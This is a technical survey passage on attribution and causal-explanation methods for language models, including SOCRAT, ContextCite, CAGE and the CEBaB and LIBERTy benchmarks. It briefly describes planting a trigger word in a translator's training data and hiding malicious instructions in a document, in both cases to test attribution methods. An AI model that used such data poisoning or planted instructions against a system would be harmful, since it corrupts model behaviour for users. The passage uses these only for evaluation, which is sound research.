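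Researchers have also used grammar in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a reward model, which gives a complete answer a single score. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides this score among the phrases of the answer. It takes the phrases from a constituency parse, blanks out those that a mask excludes, and estimates each phrase's share with Owen values. For long answers it uses sentences instead of phrases. On three tasks, including summarization, models trained with the divided score learned faster and reached higher rewards than models that received the whole score at the end.

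Cao and colleagues prove that dividing the reward does not change which behavior is best. The same is true of any division with the same total, so the proof gives no reason to prefer grammatical phrases. The faster training shows that the shares are useful, but it is only indirect evidence that the reward model responds to those phrases as units.

### Whose grouping does the tree show?

A grammatical tree shows how the model responds only to the groups in the parse. LS-Tree gives a phrase's node a score of zero if the model does nothing special with the phrase, but it cannot discover a group that crosses the parse's boundaries. Two of the most informative groups in this literature cross them. The parse of "a waste of good performance" puts "good" with "performance", so "waste of good" has no node. The parse of "Her acting never fails to impress" joins "never" to "fails to impress", so "never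 fails" has no node either. LS-Tree would detect an interaction in both examples but assign it to a larger phrase.

HEDGE can find these groups, but it always returns a complete tree, even for a model that has no groups. In a model that only adds up word weights, every interaction in the raw score is zero, so ties and rounding errors would decide the cuts, yet the tree would look as detailed as any other. Readers couldn't tell this from the phrase scores alone, but they could if the tree also showed the interaction at each cut.

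Some evidence suggests that language models represent hierarchies internally. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma et al., 2026) uses linear probes to recover the depth of nodes in a tree, and the distances between them, from models' internal states. Removing the relevant part of those states hurt performance on artificial tasks that required moving through a tree, so the models were using it. Similar but weaker structure appeared in mathematical reasoning. These tasks have a tree built in, so the results do not show that a model judging a film review combines words in the order a parser would.

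An analyst can check a particular grouping, such as whether "good" belongs with "waste" or with "performance", by querying the model six times. The queries are the full phrase, the phrase without each of the three words in turn, the phrase without "waste" and "good", and the phrase without "good" and "performance". They give the interaction of "good" with each of the other two words while the rest of the phrase stays in place. If both interactions are large, no tree can show them equally well, because "good" has to join one of the words before the other.

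## Causal links between input words and output words

A phrase hierarchy explains one number, such as the probability that a review is negative. A translation consists of many words, and each may depend on a different part of the original, so an explanation has to match input words with output words. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's method, SOCRAT (structured-output causal rationalizer), does this for any system that turns one text into another. It samples variants of the input sentence, records the system's output for each, estimates how strongly each input word influences each output word, and sorts the words into groups. It needs only the output text, not probabilities, so it could also explain a human's translations.

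### From variants to coefficients

SOCRAT's autoencoder generates variants of a sentence by drawing latent vectors from a normal distribution around the sentence's own vector and decoding them. Widening the distribution makes the variants more diverse but less sensible. For "Students said they looked forward to his class", the results ranged from "Students said they looked around to his class" to "What having they: visit to his language?"

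SOCRAT then reduces each variant $\tilde x$ to a row of zeros and ones. The entry $\phi_i(\tilde x)$ is 1 if the variant contains the $i$-th word of the original sentence and 0 if it doesn't. In the first variant above, "forward" gets a 0 and every other original word gets a 1. The new word "around" has no entry. For each word $y_j$ of the original output, a logistic regression predicts whether the new output $\tilde y$ also contains that word:

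$$P(y_j \in \tilde y \mid \tilde x) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \theta_{ij}\,\phi_i(\tilde x)\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

A coefficient $\theta_{ij}$ of 2 means that the presence of input word $i$ multiplies the odds of output word $j$ by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, if the other entries stay the same. The Bayesian regression starts from a normal distribution with the same positive mean for every coefficient, then updates it using the variants. This gives an estimate $\theta_{ij}$ with a margin of uncertainty $\hat\theta_{ij}$, which is wide when the variants contain little information about a word.

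The formula has no constant, so a variant with none of the original words gets a probability of $\sigma(0)$, or 50%, for every output word. But a translation of an unrelated sentence would almost never contain "Klasse", the German for "class". To predict that "Klasse" disappears when "class" does, the regression has to give negative coefficients to words that remain, such as "they" and "his". Those words would then seem to suppress "Klasse" even though they have no effect on it, which adding a constant would fix.

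### Cutting the graph into groups

The coefficients form a two-sided graph, with input words on one side, output words on the other and a weighted link between every pair. Two sentences of nine words have 81 links, too many to read. SOCRAT therefore divides the words into $K$ groups, each with some input and some output words, and tries to cut as little weight as possible. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if input word $i$ and output word $j$ end up in different groups and 0 otherwise. The best grouping minimizes

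$$\sum_{i,j}\theta_{ij}\,c_{ij} \;+\; \max_{|S| \le \Gamma}\ \sum_{(i,j) \in S}\hat\theta_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

The first term is the total weight of the cut links. The second allows for error by adding the largest increase in that total that could result if up to $\Gamma$ of those links were as strong as their margins permit. The analyst chooses the whole number $\Gamma$, and setting $\Gamma = 0$ ignores uncertainty.

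Take an invented translation of "black dogs sleep" as "schwarze Hunde schlafen", with these weights:

| | schwarze | Hunde | schlafen |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 3.0 ± 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| dogs | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 2.8 ± 0.5 | 0.8 ± 1.0 |
| sleep | 0 | 0 | 2.5 ± 0.5 |

"Dogs" has links to all three German words because the adjective and the verb both take plural endings. For two groups, the cheapest cuts keep each English word with its German counterpart:

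| Grouping | Cost with Γ = 0 | Cost with Γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "black dogs" and "sleep" | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| "black" and "dogs sleep" | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| "dogs" and "black … sleep" | 1.8 | 2.8 |

If the analyst ignores uncertainty, SOCRAT cuts the link between "dogs" and "schlafen". But that link could be as strong as 1.8, so cutting the link between "dogs" and "schwarze" is safer when $\Gamma = 1$.

SOCRAT ranks the groups by how little weight connects them to the rest of the graph, and treats the most self-contained group as the most important. A group of words that hardly influence anything could therefore rank first. Negative coefficients are also a problem, because cutting a negative link lowers the objective that the method minimizes. The method therefore tends to separate an input word from an output word that the input word suppresses, even though suppression is also an influence.

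### What SOCRAT found

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested SOCRAT on a pronunciation dictionary of about 130,000 words, with letters as the input and sounds as the output. The variants were real dictionary words within two letter changes of the original, so this test didn't involve the autoencoder. They matched letters to sounds by hand for 100 words. SOCRAT's alignment error rate, which reflects both missing and false links, was about ten points higher than that of a specialized alignment program trained on the full dictionary. This is a good result for a method that used only each word's neighbours. No other experiment in the paper has a numerical score.

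Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then compared three English-to-German translators, a human, a Microsoft system and a neural network, using 100 variants of "Students said they looked forward to his class". The translations differed, but the groups mostly followed the same two phrases. The human's coefficients were higher overall than those of the other two. They suggest that the human translated more coherently, perhaps because people carry over information from one sentence to the next. The coefficients may also have been higher because the human was told to translate word for word, as far as possible, when a variant had no direct translation, which would tie the output words more closely to the input.

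For the neural network, the groups broadly agreed with its attention weights. This is weak evidence that the groups are correct, because attention is an unreliable guide to what a model uses. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) found that average attention identified influential sentences almost as well as deletion experiments did for the language model Llama-3-8B, but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

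SOCRAT also revealed the weakness of a dialogue system trained on film subtitles. When given "What do you mean it doesn't matter?", the system replied "I don't know". Only "What" and "you" had much influence on this reply, so the system had probably memorized a connection between question words and stock answers, even though the reply seems to show some understanding.

In the most convincing experiment, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola planted a false association in a translator's training data. They took about 6,000 pairs of sentences in which the French used the informal "tu" and added "However" to the start of the English. They trained the translator on these and a million pairs without "however". It translated "However, you might think this is good" with "tu", and SOCRAT found strong links from "However" to "tu" and to its verb, "peux". When they removed "However" and translated the sentence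 again, the French became formal, which confirms the link without relying on the regression.

Finally, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola looked for gender bias in Microsoft's English-to-French system. For English sentences that did not specify gender, the system chose masculine forms for doctors and professors, and feminine forms for charming or compassionate dancers and nurses. SOCRAT found strong links from "charming" to "danseuse" (a female dancer) and from "doctor" to "ce", the masculine "this". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that grammar does not explain the strength of these links. This is a fair point about "charming", but "ce" has to agree with the French noun "médecin", which is traditionally masculine. Changing only "charming" to "talented" would test whether "charming" leads the system to choose the feminine form.

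### When a coefficient is a causal effect

Every query is an intervention on the input, so if a system always gives the same output for the same input, any difference between two outputs must come from a difference between the inputs. But SOCRAT attributes the difference to individual words, and its variants often change several words at once. For example, the variant "Some students said they really went to his class" adds "some" and "really" and replaces "looked forward" with "went".

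If "looked" and "forward" always disappear together, the variants determine only the sum of their coefficients. The regression starts from the same assumption about both words, so it splits the sum equally, even if only "forward" affects the translation. Adding more variants of the same kind would not separate the two coefficients.

The inserted words matter too, although the regression ignores them. Imagine a translator that writes "ce" for 90% of sentences about a doctor, 90% of those about a teacher and 10% of those about a nurse. A regression on "doctor" alone, with a constant, gives these coefficients for "ce":

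| What replaces "doctor" | "ce" without "doctor" | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| always "teacher" | 90% | 0 |
| "teacher" or "nurse" equally often | 50% | 2.2 |
| always "nurse" | 10% | 4.4 |

The translator is the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the autoencoder. Each figure is still a valid comparison between "doctor" and its replacements. The result is worse if the autoencoder also drops "talented" whenever it inserts "nurse", because part of the change is then attributed to "talented", which did not cause it.

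SOCRAT's coefficient for a word is therefore a causal effect only under these assumptions:

- **No linked changes.** Whether the word is present tells us nothing about inserted words or word order elsewhere in the sentence.
- **Separate variation.** The word is missing from some variants, and not always together with the same other words.
- **Additive effects.** The original words' effects add up on the log-odds scale, with no interactions.
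- **Independent outputs.** Each output depends only on its own input. This fails if a human translator remembers earlier sentences.

Random masking removes the need for most of these assumptions. The analyst tosses a coin for each word to decide whether to keep it or replace it with a placeholder. Each word's presence is then independent of the others, and the placeholder is the only new word. The analyst can compare how often "ce" appears in the output with and without "doctor" in the input. Even if words interact, the difference estimates the Banzhaf value of "doctor", which is its average effect over all masks of the other words.

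However, most of those masks remove about half the sentence. For "not bad", the Banzhaf values are 1.4 and −0.4, while leave-one-out gives 3 and 1.2. All four are causal effects, but only the leave-one-out values apply to the complete phrase. Random error is also large in small samples. With 100 masks, the standard error of a difference in frequency can reach 10 percentage points, so an effect may have to be around 20 points to be distinguishable from noise. With the 50 variants used for the dialogue system, the standard error could reach 14 points.

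### The smallest context that gives the same word

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, criticize SOCRAT and LIME as expensive because they fit a separate model for each input. Their own method explains each generated word with a rationale, the smallest set of earlier words from which the model would still predict it. Finding the smallest set exactly would take too long, so they build one greedily:

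1. Start with no context.
2. Try adding each remaining word, and keep the one that most increases the probability of the word to be explained.
3. Stop when that word becomes the model's top prediction. Otherwise, repeat step 2.

To explain why GPT-2 predicted "constitutionality" in a sentence about a court ruling, the algorithm kept only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". A seven-word rationale from 100 words of context takes 100 + 99 + … + 94 = 679 queries.

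The algorithm needs only output probabilities, but the model must also make sensible predictions from scattered words. GPT-2 did not do this, and when given only "the" at a later position, it predicted another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on texts with randomly missing words. This requires access to the model, as does a similar remedy from Hase and colleagues.

In one test, GPT-2 was prompted for the capital of a country named earlier in a short story, after an irrelevant sentence about a dream. Greedy rationales averaged 7.1 words, compared with 14.5 for the best gradient or attention method. On 40 examples small enough for an exhaustive search, the greedy rationales were about 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible rationale. 43% of the greedy rationales contained nothing from the irrelevant sentence, compared with at most 13% for any other method.

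In a translation test, Vafa and colleagues joined pairs of unrelated German sentences. Greedy rationales contained 0.12 words from the wrong German sentence on average, compared with 0.40 for the next best method. But 9% of greedy rationales contained at least one such word, compared with 6% for gradient length. Part of the greedy method's advantage therefore comes from its shorter rationales, which have fewer chances to include a wrong word.

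A rationale also gives different information from a coefficient. It is meant to be sufficient for the prediction, not comprehensive, so if either "bland" or "tasteless" is enough on its own, the greedy algorithm stops after finding one of them.

### Tracing a response to parts of a prompt

With a chatbot, the usual question is which part of a long document led to a particular statement in the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish between contributive attribution, which finds the text that caused a statement, and corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim as a result, the sentence caused the claim but does not support it.

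Their method, ContextCite, finds causes using random masks. It keeps or deletes each sentence of the document with equal probability and measures $f(v)$, the probability that the model would still produce the original statement. It then fits a linear function to the log-odds:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{k}\Bigl(\ln\frac{f(v_k)}{1 - f(v_k)} - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ki}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

Here $v_{ki}$ is 1 if mask $k$ keeps sentence $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. Unlike SOCRAT's regression, this one includes a constant, $b$. The last term is the LASSO penalty, which lets ContextCite find the weights from very few masks, provided that only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was usually true for summaries and answers to questions. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 masks were enough for a document of 98 sentences, although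 an ordinary regression could not find 98 weights from 32 results.

With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out on three datasets and two models. The clearest evidence comes from a test with a known cause, in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a document. ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time.

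ContextCite requires token probabilities, but MExGen, the method in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, can work from text alone. After each deletion, the model generates a new response, and MExGen uses a measure of its similarity to the original response as the value function. One such measure is BERTScore, which compares the BERT embeddings of the words. The score describes the response as a whole, so it doesn't show which output words changed.

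MExGen's version of LIME alters only a few units at a time, so its queries stay close to the original text. In deletion tests covering up to 20% of the tokens, it beat the SHAP software's default method for text. On short news summaries, it scored 14.7 against the SHAP default's 10.7 for a model with available probabilities, but only 21.3 against 20.0 for a larger model that returned just text. In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners judged explanations based on BERTScore more faithful than those based on probabilities, although such a survey measures plausibility. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still uses MExGen, with three newer language models.

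Access to the model's internals greatly reduces the computation these explanations need. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which learns how much to rely on each of a model's attention heads, the components that compute its attention weights. It is trained to predict the effects of random deletions on 2,000 examples. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but each later explanation takes less than half the time of a single run and is about as accurate as one based on many deletions. After roughly 2,000 explanations, AT2 has used less computation in total, including training, than a method that runs the model on 32 masked inputs per explanation.

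*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of model evaluations needed to estimate the effect of deleting each token doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The proof assumes that the model's higher-order responses to partial masking shrink quickly enough. The algorithm needs gradients, so someone who can only query the model can't use it.

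### Influence through earlier output

A language model generates each token from the input and the tokens it has already generated, so an input word can affect an output word directly or by changing the words before it. SOCRAT has the system translate each variant of the input from scratch, so its coefficients combine both effects. In the planted example, "However" may have affected "peux" only by making the translator choose "tu", since French grammar then requires "peux". ContextCite holds the earlier part of the response fixed when it scores a statement, so it measures only the direct effect.

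In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that an attribution score has no definite meaning until the analyst states which tokens can receive credit and what stays fixed. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", but "black" accounts for its meaning. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to one model's answers to 120 questions. The model's earlier output received 29% of the total score and the question 25%. When Nguyen stopped the earlier output from receiving credit, nearly half of the five highest-scored prompt tokens changed on average. Someone who saw high scores on the output might wrongly conclude that the prompt hardly mattered.

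Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow both routes. Their method, CAGE, scores the influence of every earlier sentence on each generated sentence. It replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of these direct influences, the total influence is

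$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $A^2$ covers routes through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ through two, and so on. Suppose a model writes a calculation that depends 90% on the prompt's first sentence and 10% on its second. It then writes an answer that depends 80% on the calculation and 20% on the second sentence. The first sentence has no direct influence on the answer, but its total influence is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second has 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

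Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. They measured what share of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal part of the credit. With scores based on replacing one sentence at a time, adding CAGE's indirect routes raised this share from 0.262 to 0.437 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Across five scoring methods and four models, CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. It also did better in all 40 deletion tests on these problems. The deletion tests are better evidence because, unlike the first measure, they don't require assuming that the model relied about equally on every relevant sentence. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with ContextCite.

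CAGE doesn't allow negative influence, so a sentence that made the answer less likely gets no score. It also sets the prompt's total influence on each generated sentence to 1, even if the model wrote that sentence entirely from memory.

A model's memory also complicates the other methods. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared how four methods, including ContextCite, ranked passages before and after fine-tuning had taught the model some of the information in them. For Llama 3 8B, the rankings before and after overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. But as with the deciding examples in Ye and colleagues' tests, a low score is correct if the model no longer needs the passage. To check whether a low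 score means "irrelevant" or "already known", a user can ask the question again without the document. If the model gives the same answer, it may not have needed the passage.

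## Causal effects of concepts in a text

Suppose a model predicts five stars for a restaurant review that says "we scraped our plates clean", and we want to know how a concept, food quality, affected the prediction. Scores for words or sentences cannot tell us whether the model would have predicted fewer stars if the food had been bad. Deleting the phrase leaves a review that doesn't mention the food, but a diner who had eaten badly would have complained about it and might also have described the waiter less kindly. An exact answer would require the counterfactual text, which is the review the same diner would have written after a bad meal.

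### Average and individual effects

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, judge explanations by how well they estimate a concept's effect on a model's output. The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average change in the output when an intervention switches concept $C$ from value $c$ to value $c'$:

$$\text{CaCE}_f = E[f(X) \mid do(C = c')] - E[f(X) \mid do(C = c)]$$

Here $X$ is the text and $f(X)$ is the model's output, either a single number or a list of class probabilities. The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) starts from one text $x$ and keeps its circumstances $u$, such as who wrote it and what else happened that evening:

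$$\text{ICaCE}_f(x) = E[f(X) \mid do(C = c'),\, U = u] - f(x)$$

CaCE gives a global explanation and ICaCE a local one. Both depend on how concepts influence each other, as this invented causal graph illustrates:

$$\text{crowding} \to \text{food} \to \text{service} \qquad\quad \text{crowding, food, service} \to \text{review} \to \text{predicted stars}$$

The restaurant is crowded on half of evenings. The food is bad on 80% of crowded evenings and 20% of quiet ones. Diners who get bad food often argue with the waiter, so the service is bad 60% of the time after bad food and 20% of the time after good food. Every review mentions all three concepts. The model starts at 5 stars and subtracts 1 for crowding, 1.5 for bad food and 1 for bad service.

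Crowding is a confounder, because it affects the food and also affects the review by another route. Service is a mediator, because the food affects the review partly through it. The estimated effect of bad food depends on how the analyst treats these two concepts:

| Comparison | Bad food | Good food | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews as they occur | 2.1 | 4.6 | −2.5 |
| Set the food, let the service follow | 2.4 | 4.3 | −1.9 |
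| Set the food, keep the service the same | | | −1.5 |

The first comparison exaggerates the effect, because reviews of bad food come mostly from crowded evenings. The total effect, which the CaCE formula measures, is −1.9 and includes the effect of the arguments with the waiter, while the direct effect of −1.5 excludes it. To find out whether a hiring model responds to gender itself, an analyst would want the direct effect, with the applicant's qualifications unchanged.

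Individual effects vary around the average. For 40% of diners, bad food would turn good service into bad, and the rating would fall by 2.5 stars. For the other 60%, it would fall by 1.5 stars, so the average effect is again −1.9.

### Estimates from concept labels

The simplest estimator runs the model on many reviews and subtracts the average score of those with good food from the average score of those with bad food. It needs only model queries and a food label for each review. It gives the same estimate for every review, which is −2.5 in the toy example.

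The *S-learner*, which Abraham and colleagues borrowed from research on treatment effects, fits a regression that predicts the model's output from the labels of all the concepts. The regression is a global surrogate whose features are concepts instead of words. To explain a review, the S-learner changes the food label, keeps the other labels and compares the regression's predictions before and after the change. In the toy example, the regression would recover the model's rule and give an effect of −1.5. The S-learner removes the influence of crowding, but only because crowding has a label. It also holds the service fixed, so it misses the part of the food's effect that passes through the service.

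### Changing the model's representation

Other estimators leave the text alone and remove the concept from the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. CausaLM, which Amir Feder and colleagues published in 2021, retrains the language model underneath the classifier with two extra tasks. One penalizes the model if its representation still reveals the concept, and the other makes it retain a likely confounder. A new classifier $f'$ learns to predict ratings from the new representation $\phi'(x)$, and the estimated effect is

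$$f'(\phi'(x)) - f(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the original representation. The two terms come from different networks, so part of the difference may be due to the retraining itself.

Concept erasure keeps the original model. It finds a direction $v$, of length 1, that separates representations of good food from those of bad food, then removes the part of the representation $h$ that lies along it:

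$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, then $h' = (0, 4)$. If a model outputs half the first number plus a quarter of the second, its output would drop from 2.5 to 1, an estimated effect of −1.5. One direction seldom holds all the linear information about a concept, so INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a new separator on the result and repeats the projection. Abraham and colleagues repeated it ten times, although the separators were no more accurate than chance after four or five rounds. LEACE, a newer method, removes all the linear information in one calculation.

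Erasure does not control for confounding. If most reviews of bad food also mention crowds, the direction that separates good food from bad will partly encode crowding, so erasing it will also remove some information about crowding. CausaLM and erasure also estimate the effect of a review no longer mentioning the food, rather than the effect of the food changing from good to bad.

### Edits written by a language model

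In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write the counterfactual text. They prompt it to change a given concept while keeping the confounders fixed. They let the mediators change when estimating a total effect, but keep them fixed too when estimating a direct effect. The analyst then runs the explained model on both texts and subtracts one output from the other. The edits don't depend on the explained model, so the analyst can reuse them to explain any number of models.

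It is hard to know how far the mediators should change. In an example from Gat and colleagues, a patient reports a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and a bad cough can cause a sore throat. They told GPT-4 to make the cough weaker and pointed out that this could affect the throat. One edit left the sore throat much as it was, and another made it milder. Each could be right for some patients, but the estimated average effect is correct only if the throat improves in the right share of edits, and Gat and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not have learned that share. In the toy example, the correct effect is −1.9, but an editor that never changes the service would give −1.5, and one that always makes it bad would give −2.3.

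A fluent edit may also fail to do what the prompt asked. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven open models to revise an input so that their own answer would change to a given target. Llama-3.1-70B was asked to revise an arithmetic problem so that the answer would be 25, but the correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model itself answered 26. On arithmetic problems, most of the models reached their target less than 10% of the time. These edits targeted answers rather than concepts, and arithmetic is harder to edit than a restaurant review, but the failures are a good reason to check edits before relying on them.

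### Matching to a similar real text

Matching looks for an existing text that could stand in for the counterfactual. For the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", Gat and colleagues give "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" as a match with good service. The two agree on food, ambiance and noise and differ on service. They also differ in everything that has no label, such as the dish and the style. Averaging over the $K$ best matches $m_1(x), \dots, m_K(x)$ reduces the resulting noise:

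$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(m_k(x)) - f(x)\bigr]$$

Matching methods differ in how they measure similarity. *Approx*, the baseline from Abraham and colleagues, picks a random review that a classifier predicts has the required labels. Other methods compare embeddings, and Gat and colleagues trained an encoder for this using edits from ChatGPT. Training moves each review's embedding closer to those of its correct edits and of reviews with the right labels, and further from those of reviews with the wrong labels and of edits that changed the wrong concept. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generating an edit, but its quality is limited by the available texts.

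| Estimator | Access to the explained model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | queries | labels for the concept |
| S-learner | queries | labels for all concepts |
| CausaLM | training procedure | labels for the concept and a confounder |
| Concept erasure | weights | labels for the concept |
| Edits | queries | a language model and a list of confounders |
| Matching | queries | a collection of labelled texts |

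A black-box analyst can therefore use every method here except CausaLM and concept erasure.

### Ranking concepts in the right order

Many users only want to know which concepts matter most. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method $S$ order-faithful if, on average, it ranks any two concept changes in the order of their true effects:

$$E[S(C_1)] > E[S(C_2)] \iff \text{CaCE}_f(C_1) > \text{CaCE}_f(C_2)$$

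Group averages fail this test in the toy example. Crowding lowers the rating by 1 star directly and by another 1.14 by making bad food more likely, so its total effect is −2.14. Comparing group averages also gives −2.14, because nothing confounds crowding. For food, the comparison gives −2.5 when the true total effect is −1.9, so it wrongly ranks food above crowding. The S-learner also ranks food first, with −1.5 against −1, which is the correct order for direct effects but not for total effects.

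Gat and colleagues argue that a method has to approximate counterfactuals to get the order right. Their theorem has two parts:

1. **Approximate counterfactuals are enough.** Suppose the model's output on each substitute text equals its output on the true counterfactual plus an error that averages zero. The errors then cancel, the average estimate equals the CaCE, and the order is correct.
2. **Non-causal methods can always fail.** Consider a method that uses only the texts, the model's outputs and the labels of the concept in question. For any situation in which it ranks two concepts correctly, there is another with a hidden confounder in which all these data look the same but the true order is reversed. The method gives the same ranking in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them.

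The proof of the second part uses an invented model whose output depends directly on the hidden confounder. A real text classifier could respond to a confounder only through traces in the text. The toy example is better evidence for the practical point because its model uses only the review.

The first part depends heavily on the assumption about errors. An editor that never changes the service gets −1.5 instead of −1.9, and this error of 0.4 doesn't shrink as it edits more reviews. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that any particular language model or matching method will rank concepts correctly. Checking that requires a test against counterfactuals from another source.

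### CEBaB: counterfactuals written by people

CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) provides such a test for restaurant reviews. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid workers to rewrite each one so that its opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise became positive, negative or absent, while keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled each text for the four concepts, and five gave it an overall star rating. In 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the target concept had changed as intended.

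Two versions of a review that differ in one concept give a direct measurement. Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict stars and averaged the change in its prediction when a concept went from negative to positive:

| Concept | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

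Changing the food from good to bad lowers BERT's predicted rating by 1.9 stars on average. Service and ambiance also affect BERT's predictions more than they affect people's ratings. Removing praise for the food lowers BERT's prediction by only 0.82 stars, so an estimator that can only erase a concept would greatly understate the effect of bad food.

Abraham and colleagues score an explanation by comparing its estimate with the measured effect on each review, using three distances. Both the estimate and the measured effect are lists of changes in class probabilities. The cosine distance depends only on their direction, the norm difference depends only on their size, and the L2 distance (ordinary straight-line distance) depends on both. Suppose the true effect on the negative, neutral and positive classes is (0.6, 0, −0.6). An estimate of (0.3, 0, −0.3) has the right direction but half the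 size, so its cosine distance is 0 and the other two are 0.42. An estimate of (−0.6, 0, 0.6) has a norm difference of 0, but its cosine distance is 2 and its L2 distance is 1.70.

The table gives the errors for BERT with five rating classes. TCAV measures how quickly the output changes as the representation moves in the concept's direction, and ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide credit among the concepts. Both need the model's weights. The random baseline subtracts one random set of probabilities from another.

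| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Approx (matching) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| S-learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Group averages | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

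Picking a random review with the right labels had the best average. Only the S-learner clearly beat it on any distance, since INLP's lead on cosine is within the variation between training runs. Access to the weights brought little benefit. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which ignore whether the food went from good to bad or from bad to good, and to CausaLM and INLP, which only estimate the effect of removing a concept. Still, these four methods don't give users who ask about the effect of bad food the answer they need.

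Gat and colleagues then tested edits on CEBaB, with five explained models that included two versions of Llama 2. These are the averages of the three distances:

| Method | One edit or match | Ten edits or matches |
|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with their trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
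| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |

On CEBaB, edits had about half the error of the best matching method. But when Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the collection searched for matches, the error of their matching method fell from 0.52 to 0.09. Matching did worse than edits mainly because the collection rarely contained a close match.

### LIBERTy: counterfactuals from a known causal model

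CEBaB has only four concepts, none of which affects another, and its counterfactuals are people's guesses about what a diner would have written. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid the guesswork by inventing the world that the texts come from. They write equations for how the concepts influence each other, draw values from the equations and have GPT-4o turn the values into a text. In the dataset of job applications, for example, education has four levels from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate):

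$$\text{education} = \min\bigl(3,\ \max(0,\ \text{round}(0.4\,(\text{race} + \text{age} + \text{gender}) + \varepsilon))\bigr)$$

Race, age group and gender are numerical codes, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Suppose a woman (gender code 0) has race and age codes that add up to 2, and her noise is 0.5. The sum is 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. To find the counterfactual for a man (code 1), Toker and colleagues keep the noise at 0.5 and recalculate. The sum is now 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's degree, and the change carries through to work experience and every other concept that depends on education. GPT-4o then writes the new application from the same invented personal details and outline as before, with its temperature set to zero, which removes the randomness from its word choice.

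In the three datasets, a model predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from forum posts about symptoms, and the quality of job applicants from their personal statements. The texts average more than 300 words. The equations only need to provide a known answer for testing explanations, and are not meant to describe real nurses or applicants.

Toker and colleagues compared eight methods of explaining five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa (a relative of BERT), T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 on the invented data, and gave Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o only instructions. The methods were edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro, five kinds of matching, LEACE, and a version of ConceptSHAP that only ranks concepts over a whole dataset.

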